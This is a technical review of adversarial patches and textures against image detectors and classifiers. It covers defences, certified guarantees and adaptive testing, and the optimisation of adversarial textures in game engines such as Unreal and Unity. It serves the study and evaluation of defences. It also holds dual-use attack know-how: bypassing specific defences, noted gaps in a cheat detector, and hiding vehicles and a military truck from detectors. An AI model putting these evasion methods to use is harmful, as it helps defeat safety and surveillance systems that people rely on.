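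Training against bounded perturbations gives some protection against patterns on clothing, even though those patterns are not bounded. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested a version of Faster R-CNN trained with a limit of 8 brightness levels. These are its average precision figures for "person", with a fresh white-box attack on each model:

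| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 37.0% | 55.5% |
| T-shirt of Xu and colleagues | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| Fabric of Hu, Huang and colleagues | 0.2% | 29.1% |
| Camouflage of Hu, Chu and colleagues | 0.3% | 39.6% |

The retrained model lost almost nothing on ordinary photographs, but it still missed most people in adversarial clothes.

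### Finding the pattern and removing it

The second option is to leave the model unchanged and try to remove the pattern from the image. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy (roughly, unpredictable pixel values). SAC and NAPGuard use separate networks trained to recognise patches.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine of these defences on eleven detectors, using patches computed without regard to the defences. Average precision was 30.7% with no defence and between 56.2% and 76.5% with one. The best, NutNet, took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD was almost as good, at 76.1%, but took about 30 seconds per image, too slow for live video.

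NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors best despite being only average at locating patches. PAD did less well on photographs of printed patches because it often mistook people for patches and removed them too.

A defence that relies on how patches usually look can miss one that looks different. SAC raised average precision by 18 points against the patches of Thys and colleagues, but made almost no difference against the dog-picture patches of Hu, Kung and colleagues (73.48% without it, 73.47% with it). In Wu, Guo and colleagues' tests, SAC cut the success rate of square patches on people from 58.7% to 12.4%. Against four kinds of patch on stop signs, the success rates with and without SAC were identical to three decimal places.

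Training the patch finder on more kinds of patch helps. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's own collection of patches raised average precision against the 2019 "invisibility cloak" patch, which was not in the collection, from 4.2% to 71.3%. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% on the same patch.

### A certificate by voting

A certificate is a proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the model's answer on a given image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

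The simplest kind relies on votes. A classifier labels each cell of a 5 by 5 grid without seeing the others, which gives n = 25 votes per image. A square patch no wider than a cell can overlap at most two columns and two rows, so it touches at most k = 4 cells. In the worst case, the attacker controls all four votes and switches them from the leading label to the runner-up. The leader loses 4 and the runner-up gains 4, so the gap shrinks by 2k = 8.

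| Votes for leader, runner-up, others | Lead | After the worst patch | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 6, 4 | 9 | 11 to 10 | Yes |
| 14, 6, 5 | 8 | 10 to 10 | Depends on the tie rule |
| 13, 7, 5 | 6 | 9 to 11 | No |

A lead of more than 8 therefore guarantees the result. A smaller lead does not mean an attack exists, because some of the cells the patch touches might not have voted for the leader, and the classifier might resist the patch anyway.

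*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses overlapping strips instead of separate cells. One strip starts at each column, and strips that run off the edge wrap around. A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 strips of width s. On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, a 5-pixel patch touches 8 of the 32 strips if each is 4 pixels wide. The winning class then needs a lead of at least 16 votes, or 17 if a tie would go to its rival.

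"(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks" describes a defence that classifies an image from narrow strips of it. On CIFAR-10, the defence certified 57.6% of images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with 83.8% accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it certified only 13.9% against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, with 44.6% accuracy on clean images. A narrow strip of a photograph often shows too little to tell what is in it.

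### Masking with a guarantee

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, turned this around. The classifier sees nearly the whole image each time, with one square masked out. The masks overlap enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one of them covers it completely. Most masked copies still show the patch, however, so the attacker may control the majority and a simple vote would fail. PatchCleanser therefore works in two rounds:

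1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these two-mask answers agree with the first, output it.
3. If no minority answer passes, output the majority answer.

The second round works because once a mask covers the patch, the image is harmless, and adding another mask should not change the answer. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will cover it, and the answers will not all agree.

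If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, the defence is guaranteed to label the attacked image correctly, whatever the patch contains. A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round, because the mask that covers the patch produces the right answer. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round for the same reason. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority and passes the second round.

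The amount of computation depends on the number of masks. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the masks must be spaced s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ pixels apart and be p + s − 1 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and covering 8% of the image. If the classifier gives the same label under every mask, the image takes 36 classifications instead of one. Three positions in each direction reduce this to 9, but each mask covers 18% of the image and is more likely to hide the object.

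On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that PatchCleanser is about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than an undefended model, but that strong certified defences typically need 10 to 100 times the computation. Earlier fast defences, which let each part of the network see only a small area, scored at least 30 points below the best. PatchCURE combines the two designs. Its fastest version runs at about the speed of an undefended model and certifies over 18 points more than earlier fast defences. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per image.

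Detectors are harder to certify because they have to find every object. DetectorGuard, which *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes as the first certified defence against patches that hide objects, raises an alarm if it finds signs of an object that the detector's boxes do not account for. It lowers performance on clean images by less than 1%. Guaranteeing an alarm instead of the right answer is called certified detection, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) notes that it can cover more images than guaranteeing the right answer. However, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that an attacker can keep triggering the alarm, which is no help to a car without a human driver.

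ObjectSeeker gives guarantees for detectors by running them on many masked copies of the image. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. In the 2025 benchmark, with one patch in view of YOLOv3, average precision was 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. That comparison favours NutNet, because the patch was not designed to evade it. Patch certificates assume a limit on the number and size of patches, and an adversarial pattern covering a whole dress would probably exceed that limit.

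### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation provides a different kind of certificate, suited to bounded perturbations. It gives each pixel a range of possible values and works out, layer by layer, the range that each neuron's output could take. If every input to a neuron can vary by up to ε, their weighted sum can vary by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The usual non-linear step replaces negative values with zero, so applying it to each end of the range gives the new range.

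Take a tiny network with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

Its score is h₁ − h₂, and a positive score means that an object is present. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, h₁ is 1.3, h₂ is 0.6 and the score is 0.7. Now let each input vary by ε = 0.1. The first neuron can vary by 3ε and the second by 2ε:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| h₂ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
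| Score | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 |

The score stays positive, so no change within the limit can hide the object. The bound is pessimistic because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and these occur at different inputs: h₁ is lowest when x₁ = 0.7, and h₂ is highest when x₁ = 0.9. The lowest score any input can produce is 0.4. With ε = 0.15, the bound falls to −0.05 and can no longer rule out an attack that hides the object, although the true minimum is still 0.25.

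In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, and with ordinary training the bounds are usually too wide to prove anything. Training on the worst-case scores remedies this by pushing the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow.

Interval bounds have not worked well against patches. Levine and Feizi report that the first certified patch defence, which used interval bounds, certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 57.6% for their own method. The developers of the earlier defence thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

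### A detector of cheating overlays

Interval bounds have been more useful against cheating in games, where a program can alter every pixel on the screen slightly. In *Robust Vision-Based Cheat Detection in Competitive Gaming*, Jonnalagadda, Frosio and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that detects from the finished screen image whether cheating software has drawn on it, for example to show opponents behind walls. The software could also add an adversarial pattern to hide its drawings from the classifier.

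The researchers used two popular shooter games and three real cheating programs. They replayed recorded matches with the cheats running and captured frames with and without the overlay, which gave 2,661 frames for training and 2,980 for testing. The best version classified 89% of the test frames correctly. When the cheats were set to draw as little as possible, accuracy was 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on one cheating program detected only 17% of the frames altered by another program in the same game, so a new cheat would probably require retraining.

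False alarms matter more than missed frames when detecting cheats. A match has many thousands of frames, so the classifier can miss most of the cheating frames and still catch a cheat, but even a rare false alarm could get an honest player banned. The researchers therefore changed the training loss so that the network also estimates its own uncertainty. They also ran the network repeatedly on each frame with random parts switched off, and ignored the frame if the answers differed. This version flagged 519 of 1,490 cheating frames and none of the 1,490 clean ones.

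To protect it, they trained with interval bounds on the cheating frames only. A cheat has no reason to make a clean frame look suspicious, so the other direction needs no protection. They then attacked the network with changes of up to 0.0125 per pixel, about 3 brightness levels:

| Training | Detections that survived the strongest attack tried | Guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | None |
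| With uncertainty estimate | 78% | None |
| With uncertainty estimate and two-sided bounds | 99.8% | 65% |
| With uncertainty estimate and one-sided bounds | 100% | 73% |

These percentages are shares of the cheating frames that each network confidently detected before the attack. The last network confidently detected 628 of 1,490 cheating frames, with one false alarm. The survival figures come from three standard attacks with full access to the network, while the 73% holds for any change of that size.

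The tests leave two gaps that a cheat developer could exploit. First, all three attacks were designed to change the network's answer and none to make it uncertain, even though the system doesn't report frames on which the network is uncertain. Second, the guarantee covers only faint changes across the screen. Jonnalagadda and colleagues argue that stronger changes would spoil the picture for the cheating player, but a strong pattern confined to one corner might not bother that player much.

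### Checks outside the model

An owner can also check the detector's output against something the pattern doesn't affect, most obviously a second sensor. A lidar, for example, measures distances with laser pulses, and a pattern printed on a T-shirt doesn't change the wearer's shape. Attackers can inject false points into a lidar's data, but fooling both sensors at once should be harder than fooling one.

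Earlier frames from the same camera are a cheaper source of evidence. A real stop sign doesn't vanish in the middle of the road, and its box normally shrinks or slides out of view before it disappears. Wu, Guo and colleagues use this in one version of their defence. A tracker predicts where each object should be next. If an object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system starts a slower and more robust detector to look for it. (A viewer that can move has another option, which is to look again from a different angle.)

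The three-frame wait is a compromise, because a one-frame wait stops more attacks but lets ordinary detector glitches keep triggering the slow detector. In an outdoor test, the attack succeeded in 3.3% of frames with a one-frame wait, 5.8% with three frames and 7.9% with five. At 40 kilometres an hour and 20 frames per second, a vehicle travels about 1.7 metres in three frames. In a driving simulator, the system never missed a patched stop sign at speeds up to 35 kilometres an hour and occasionally missed one at 40.

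The check works only if the model has detected the object at least once. A pattern that works from the moment a sign comes into view would never trigger it, although most printed patterns fail at long range. The check also doesn't protect against fake objects.

### Why published defences fail later

In 2020, Levine and Feizi reported that another team had broken what was then the leading practical patch defence for ImageNet. The defence was 71% accurate on clean images and 14% accurate under the new attack. Defences often fail like this because their makers tested them with attacks that did not account for the defence, or that did but got no useful gradient through it.

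The three-pixel detector from earlier, whose score is s = 2p₁ − p₂ + 0.5p₃ + 0.5, shows how an attack can fail for lack of a useful gradient. If the owner adds a defence that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before it reaches the detector, a pattern of (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) becomes (1, 0, 1), which gives a score of 3 and a confidence of 0.95. A tiny change to any pixel doesn't alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops at once, which makes the defence look perfect.

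The attacker can get around this with the straight-through estimator, which rounds normally when computing the score but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (2, −1, 0.5) again, and one step of 0.2 gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), which rounds to (0, 1, 0). The confidence drops to 0.38, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the person. Without the defence, the same step would have left the confidence at 0.71, so here the rounding made the attack easier.

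Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem in their 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Such a defence makes harmful patterns hard to find by following the gradient, but does not remove them. That paper and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, are standard references for testing defences.

Zhang and colleagues give figures that show how much difference an adaptive attack can make. They ran several defences on videos of people in adversarial clothes whose makers had known nothing of those defences. They then designed new clothes against each defence and tested them on computer-rendered people. ASD is their own method. The figures are average precision for an ordinarily trained Faster R-CNN:

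| Defence | Fabric, not adaptive | Fabric, adaptive | Camouflage, not adaptive | Camouflage, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 80.4% | 2.3% | 92.9% | 0.7% |
| SAC | 60.8% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| LGS | 0.4% | 3.9% | 98.8% | 4.3% |
| ASD | 85.9% | 15.9% | 19.0% | 4.7% |

Printing and filming account for some of the gap, but almost certainly not most of it, because the undefended detector missed nearly everyone on film too.

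### How to run an adaptive test

A sound test gives the attacker every reasonable advantage and then checks that the attack itself is working.

1. Write down the attacker's goal, the size and placement of the pattern, and the rule for counting a success before running anything.
2. Give the attacker the whole system, including the defence's code, weights and settings. Only random numbers drawn at run time may stay secret.
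3. Compute the gradient through the defence as well as the model. Where a step such as rounding or masking blocks the gradient, use an approximation.
4. If the defence is random, average the loss over many random draws, as an attacker does for viewing conditions.
5. If the defence includes a separate check, add a term to the loss for evading that check and try several weights for it.
6. Ask what the defence assumes about patterns, and build one that breaks the assumption.
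7. Look for signs that the optimisation is failing. More steps or a larger patch should not make the attack weaker, and an attack with full access should do at least as well as one without. A patch that covers the entire object should nearly always win.
8. Report the strongest attack found, along with accuracy on clean images and running time.

Even a careful test gives only an upper limit on the defence's robustness, because someone may find a stronger attack later. A certificate gives a lower limit. PatchCleanser's accuracy on ImageNet, for example, is at least 62.1% under any patch its certificate covers.

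### Patch defences in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 benchmark found that adaptive attacks substantially defeat existing patch defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and LGS failed once the attacker made the patch smooth. PAD was the most resistant, which the benchmark attributes to its large segmentation model, because that model makes gradients hard to use. The benchmark credits randomness for the resistance of another defence, DIFFender. Both explanations are reasons to try steps 3 and 4 harder before trusting the result.

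Zhang and colleagues went further in attacking their own method, ASD. It splits the image into coarse and fine detail, and blurs any area where the contrast is unusually high. For a two-by-two block of pixels, with a and b above c and d, one of its measures is (b + d − a − c)/2. If both left pixels are 0.2 and both right pixels are 0.8, the block scores 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.17, so ASD blurs it.

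An attacker who knows the threshold can keep every pixel of the pattern between 0.415 and 0.585, so that no block scores above 0.17 and ASD never triggers. This reduced average precision to 58.8%, compared with 71.7% when the attacker followed the gradient through the defence and 83.8% when the attacker did not know about the defence. Because the low-contrast pattern is much closer to a bounded perturbation, Zhang and colleagues added a detector adversarially trained against bounded perturbations. With both defences in place, the strongest of three adaptive attacks left average precision at 88.0%, and the low-contrast attack became the weakest of the three.

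That is the result for a patch held in front of the body. The averages over four kinds of adaptive attack, including T-shirts and full clothing, are lower:

| Detector | Adversarial training alone | Best other defence added | ASD added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 33.4% | 47.0% | 68.7% |
| FCOS | 21.5% | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 47.7% | 53.1% | 57.8% |

The 10-point lead over previous methods that Zhang and colleagues report for YOLOv8 is measured against adversarial training alone. LGS with adversarial training is less than 5 points behind, and it beats ASD on camouflage clothing. The full method takes 2.5 times as long as the detector by itself. The attack that includes a penalty for triggering ASD was tested with only one penalty weight, so a stronger version may exist.

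Wu, Guo and colleagues instead use randomness, generating ten slightly different versions of the detector for every frame. Each version also shuffles the image's pixels within small blocks differently. A patch seldom fools all ten, so the system looks for places where their outputs differ. Running all ten takes 13 times as long as running the plain detector. In a test on someone else's vehicle, the defence cut the success rate of one printed patch from 75.9% to 31.0%. The improvement was much larger on their own outdoor course, where the success rate with the defence averaged 2.5%.

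For the adaptive test, the attacker knew the system and could generate sample detectors, but did not know which ones it would use. The attacker optimised each patch on the plain detector and either two or ten samples:

| Attacker's knowledge | Samples | Success on the plain detector | Success on the defended system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector only | None | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Plain detector and generator | 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
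| Everything | 2 | 62.8% | 24.5% |
| Plain detector and generator | 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| Everything | 10 | 23.4% | 16.9% |

Wu, Guo and colleagues conclude that the defence remains robust and that more samples make the attacker's task harder, but the table also fits a less favourable explanation. Ten samples represent the defended system better than two, so a well-run attack should do at least as well with ten. Instead, the attack got weaker, and the patches nearly stopped working even on the plain detector. This suggests the optimisation had not finished or was using poor settings, the warning sign in step 7. Until someone repeats the test with more steps, 25.7% is best read as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

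## Putting a pattern into a game engine

A game engine is the software that draws a video game's scenes and moves the objects in them. Researchers also run experiments in engines. CARLA, a driving simulator used in many studies of adversarial patterns, runs on Unreal Engine, and other simulators run on Unity. In an engine, a pattern is a texture, a flat image wrapped around a 3D model, so nobody has to print it. But the engine alters the texture before it reaches the screen, much as printing and filming alter a poster. Most engines also can't supply the gradient that the basic loop needs.

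### From texture file to detector

Engines usually compress textures before using them. One common format represents each block of 4 by 4 texels (texture pixels) with two stored colours and two blends of them, which takes a sixth of the space. A block with red, green and blue texels can't be reproduced exactly, because the four available colours lie on a straight line in colour space.

The engine wraps the texture around the model using a UV map, which gives every corner of every triangle in the model a position on the flat image. If the map doesn't match the texture, the engine scrambles the pattern and the test is invalid. Artists often save memory by letting both sides of a model share one part of the texture. CARLA's Audi model does this, but the published camouflage textures that Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) wanted to put on it had a separate area for each side. They had to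 rebuild the car's map before using the textures in *ALLUDE*, their system for testing patterns in Unreal Engine 5.7.

A pattern loses detail as it gets farther from the camera. The engine keeps a series of smaller copies of each texture, called mipmaps, and reads from the ones that best match the object's size on screen. Suppose 1,024 texels cover one metre of a character's jacket, and the game draws 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view. At 20 metres, that metre spans 48 pixels, so the engine reads from the copies 32 and 64 texels wide. If a detector then shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, the metre spans only 16 pixels, each averaging about 4,096 of the original texels.

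Light changes the contrast. Texture files store brightness on a curve suited to human vision. The engine converts each value to an amount of light, multiplies it by the illumination, adds any reflections, and converts the result back for the screen. Take two neighbouring texels, one light and one dark:

| | Light texel | Dark texel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in the file | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
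| On screen, matte surface in half-strength light | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| On screen, same light, plus a reflection of 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

A modest reflection removes more than a third of the remaining contrast. Tests can also skip the final conversion. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that Windows applies it automatically, while a Linux server without a screen saves the unconverted values. A mid-grey of 0.5 is then saved as 0.21, so the tester scores much darker frames than a player would see.

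After drawing the scene, the engine usually processes the whole frame. It may compress the brightest values, add glow around lights, blur moving objects, and blend successive frames to smooth jagged edges. Most of these steps soften fine patterns further.

Many published tests skip all of this and instead put a plain green rectangle in the scene, then paste the pattern over it in the finished image. In *UNDREAM*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) object that a pasted pattern ignores the scene's lighting and often fails once someone puts it into the simulator properly. In a moving scene, an error of a few pixels in locating the rectangle's corners also changes how the pattern looks from frame to frame, which would not happen on a real object.

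### What changes when the world is virtual

A virtual world has no ink, lens or camera noise, and no weather unless someone simulates it. This probably helps attackers. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) tested the same driving networks in a simulator and on a small physical car, and adversarial changes to the images caused fewer failures on the physical car. The paper attributes this difference to the simulator's clean images, which have more predictable pixel values.

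A virtual world also allows exact repetition and control over the scene, which a person printing a patch doesn't have. With random effects turned off, a tester can render the same frame twice and change only the texture, so any difference in the detector's output comes from the texture. Testing a random-noise texture as a control takes almost no extra work. The developer also controls every other asset, and can make a jacket matte if reflections obscure its pattern.

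### The gradient through a renderer

Write R(T, s) for the image I that the engine draws from texture T under conditions s, which include the camera's position, the lighting and the background. The attacker wants to know how the loss L changes when texel k changes. The texel affects the loss only through the screen pixels, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Tₖ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂Iᵢ) · (∂Iᵢ/∂Tₖ)

Backpropagation through the detector gives the first factor for every screen pixel i. The renderer must provide the second factor, which is how much pixel i changes when texel k changes, and this is zero for most pixels.

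Take two texels and two screen pixels in half-strength light, ignoring the brightness curve. The first pixel shows only the first texel, and the second pixel shows an equal mix of both:

I₁ = 0.5T₁
I₂ = 0.25T₁ + 0.25T₂

Suppose the detector's score for "person", which serves as the loss, rises by 2 per unit of I₁ and falls by 6 per unit of I₂. The gradient is then 2 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.25 = −0.5 for the first texel and −6 × 0.25 = −1.5 for the second, so the attacker should brighten both. An attacker who ignored the renderer and treated each texel as the matching pixel would get gradients of 2 and −6, and would wrongly darken the first texel.

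A texture has to work in more than one frame, so the attacker minimises the average

E[L(R(T, s))], with s drawn from S

where S is the range of conditions to expect. This is expectation over transformation with a full renderer in place of simple image changes. A texel that never appears in any of the sampled scenes gets a gradient of zero and keeps its starting value. When Phute, Hull and colleagues optimised the texture of a sphere from a fixed viewpoint, only the side facing the camera changed much.

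Unreal and Unity can compute R but not its derivatives. Researchers have dealt with this in four ways.

### A differentiable stand-in

The most direct solution is to optimise the texture in a differentiable renderer and then move it to the engine. In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues show how well the optimisation works when the renderer stays the same. They altered either the shape or the surface colours of plain-coloured 3D models of seven kinds of object, trying to get each object labelled as each of the other six kinds. Even for the hardest target label, the attack succeeded 98.6% to 100% of the time. They optimised each object for one known camera position and set of lights, and tested it under the same conditions.

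The proposed method for an engine with unknown settings has four steps. The attacker first adjusts the stand-in's camera until the object's outline matches the one in the engine's image, then adjusts the lights until the colours match. Next, the attacker optimises the object under slight variations of these settings, and finally tests it in the real engine.

Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, measured what is lost in the move to a game engine. They altered the textures of ten household objects in PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer with a very simple model of light, and then loaded them into SAILenv, a virtual environment built on Unity. They photographed each object from 60 directions against a plain background and computed the accuracy drop, (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before. These are the averages over the objects that the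 classifier originally recognised:

| Limit on the change | MobileNetV2, stand-in | MobileNetV2, Unity | InceptionV3, stand-in | InceptionV3, Unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 59% | 89% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 63% | 93% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 64% | 99% | 38% |

Raising the limit on changes tenfold barely helped in Unity, so the mismatch between the renderers was the main obstacle. The averages also combine very different results. For InceptionV3 in Unity, one object's accuracy fell by 100% while another's rose slightly. Meloni and colleagues did not test random textures, so part of the drop might have occurred with any change to the surface.

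Unity can't supply gradients for the texture, but they still used its images during optimisation. The classifier's gradients on those images show which areas of the screen most affect its output. Restricting the changes to these areas altered fewer texels but made the pattern somewhat less effective.

### A learned imitation of the engine

A neural network is differentiable, so an attacker can train one to reproduce the engine's images and then optimise the pattern through it. CAMOU, a 2019 paper on vehicle camouflage, trained a single network to imitate both the renderer and the detector. The attacker then needs no access to the internals of either, but any error in the imitation misdirects the search.

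*ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to imitate only the renderer and used the real detector, YOLOv3. The network was trained on 50,625 CARLA images of cars in nine colours and reached a structural similarity of 0.985 on cars in 50 colours. *ACTIVE* used triplanar mapping instead of a UV map. Triplanar mapping projects one repeating pattern onto the car from three perpendicular directions, so the same pattern fits any model of car. The loss used the detector's highest confidence for any label, not just "car", so that the pattern wouldn't merely make the detector report the car as a truck.

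They then put their pattern and several older ones on cars that had played no part in the optimisation, and rendered them in Unreal Engine 4. These are the detectors' average precision figures for "car":

| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv7 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 85.98% | 92.54% |
| Random | 66.93% | 85.65% |
| Ordinary camouflage | 60.73% | 69.62% |
| CAMOU | 60.19% | 82.67% |
| Genetic search | 58.90% | 82.18% |
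| DTA, the same team's earlier method | 32.24% | 59.39% |
| ACTIVE | 22.55% | 41.55% |

CAMOU did no better than ordinary camouflage against YOLOv3 and clearly worse against YOLOv7. The developers of a rival method ran that test, but Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues later also found CAMOU the weakest of the three published textures they tried.

*TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) uses a differentiable renderer and a neural network to hide a military truck in Unreal Engine 5. The renderer stands in for the engine and wraps the texture around the truck. The network then imitates the engine's light and shadow, using a depth map and a picture of the same truck painted plain grey, which makes the shadows easy to see. The pattern covers only the parts that someone would normally paint, such as the bodywork and tarpaulin, and not the wheels or bumper.

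They optimised against YOLOv8 and tested on 8,000 images with the truck in new positions. Average precision for "car" and "truck" combined was:

| Texture | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 73.0% | 83.8% | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary camouflage | 80.6% | 77.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Random | 67.1% | 82.0% | 59.5% | 64.7% |
| TACO | 1.0% | 31.6% | 24.1% | 26.0% |

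The random texture made little difference, so most of the effect comes from the optimisation. For FCOS, the size of the effect again depends heavily on the measure. Its average precision fell to 24.1%, but it still detected the truck in 55.1% of the images.

Two details weaken the headline figure of 1.0%. Dimitriu and colleagues describe the 8,000 test images as separate from the 17,000 training images, but elsewhere they describe running the optimiser on "the 8000 unseen samples". If that is true, they tested the texture on images used to make it. They also do not state whether they put the finished texture back into Unreal for the test or used the network's imitations of Unreal's images. The imitations' structural similarity of 0.9989 overstates the network's accuracy, because the background in each one is taken directly from the engine's picture.

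### The real engine forwards, a simpler renderer backwards

An attacker can also render every image in the real engine and use a simpler renderer only for the gradient. This extends the straight-through estimator, the trick that gets an attack past a defence that rounds pixels. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* applies it in CARLA. If c(T) is the engine's image and r(T) the simple renderer's, the detector receives

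r(T) + [c(T) − r(T)]

and backpropagation treats the bracket as a constant. The two r(T) terms cancel, so the loss is computed on exactly what the engine drew, lighting included. The gradient comes from the first term alone.

For a flat patch, the simple renderer only has to draw a rectangle in the right perspective. It doesn't need to model lighting, because brightening a texel brightens the matching part of the screen in both renderers. The gradient therefore usually has the right sign, even when its size is wrong. The two rendered images have to line up, because a shifted pixel gets another texel's gradient.

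The experiment used 20 CARLA scenes, each with a rectangle showing a piece of city art, and a version of Faster R-CNN trained to find vehicles and pedestrians. It measured average precision over the whole scene:

| Patch | Gradient method | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered art | None | 43.29% |
| Changed by up to 2 brightness levels | Engine forwards, simple renderer backwards | 33.20% |
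| Changed by up to 4 levels | Engine forwards, simple renderer backwards | 17.12% |
| Changed by up to 8 levels | Engine forwards, simple renderer backwards | 4.22% |
| Any pixel values | Ordinary, without the engine | 38.73% |
| Any pixel values | Engine forwards, simple renderer backwards | 0.00% |

Changes of 2 levels, far too faint to notice, did more damage when computed with the engine in the loop than an unrestricted patch computed without it. This is the best evidence that a pattern can seem effective when pasted into finished images but fail in the engine. However, the attack did not average over viewing conditions, so it is not known whether the faint patterns would work with a moving camera. Some of the damage also came from false detections in the background, which rose from 15 to 110 at 8 levels, while missed objects rose from 306 to 436.

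UNDREAM does the same for objects of any shape. In each round, Unreal renders a sequence of frames and the detector scores them. The gradient for the screen pixels then goes to Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer with a matching copy of the object and camera. Mitsuba updates the texture, and Unreal loads it. Matching the two scenes takes care because Unreal's vertical axis is Z and Mitsuba's is Y, and one uses left-handed coordinates and the other right-handed. Against the transformer detector DETR, with almost no limit on the changes, the textures cut mAP from 100% to 14.3% according to the paper's results table, or 6.9% according to its text.

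ALLUDE, its successor, attacked ten kinds of object in 100 combinations of weather, camera movement, detector and optimiser. The detector missed the object even without an attack in 14 of these, and the attack brought mAP below 50% in 40 of the other 86. It succeeded in all eight cases with a traffic light, but in only one of ten with a pedestrian and none of ten with a fire hydrant. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise people and hydrants mainly by their outlines, which a texture can't change. If so, it would be hard to hide a game character with a texture. However, none of the attacks ran for more than 20 rounds, compared with 500 for the unrestricted patches in the CARLA study, so a longer attack might well do better.

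### Search with the engine's output alone

The last option is query search, with the engine rendering each trial texture. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) used this method to build mosaic-like car patterns. Suryanto and colleagues describe its search as a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best textures found so far. In their comparison (table above), it performed about as well as CAMOU.

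The search needs many renderings, but a game engine can produce them quickly. For example, a search that runs for 200 generations, with 50 trial textures per generation and 40 views of each texture, would require 400,000 frames. At 60 frames per second, that would take just under two hours if the detector can process frames at the same rate. Mosaics reduce the number of values to search.

The method especially suits game developers because they can use the game itself as the renderer. The search then accounts for the game's lighting, compression and post-processing without anyone having to model them. It can alter the textures of in-game objects enough to fool a detector while keeping them close enough to the originals that players should not notice.

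### From stand-in to engine

How well a pattern works in a stand-in renderer poorly predicts how well it will work in the engine, unless the stand-in handles light well. Suryanto and colleagues tested four camouflages, first in the renderer used to make each one and then in Unreal Engine 4. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision on a car with each camouflage. With normal paint, the figure in the engine was 99.57%. The last column shows how much of the drop from that figure remained when the camouflage was moved to the engine.

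| Method | Own renderer | Unreal Engine 4 | Drop that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88.55% | 96.09% | 32% |
| FCA | 52.05% | 92.28% | 15% |
| DTA | 16.91% | 41.95% | 70% |
| ACTIVE | 1.28% | 7.29% | 94% |

DAS and FCA used an off-the-shelf differentiable renderer that can't show reflections. In the engine, reflections off the car's metallic paint hid most of both patterns. DTA and ACTIVE used networks trained on the engine's images and kept far more of their effect. The ranking of the four methods stayed the same, so a stand-in for the engine may help an attacker choose between patterns, though four methods is a small sample.

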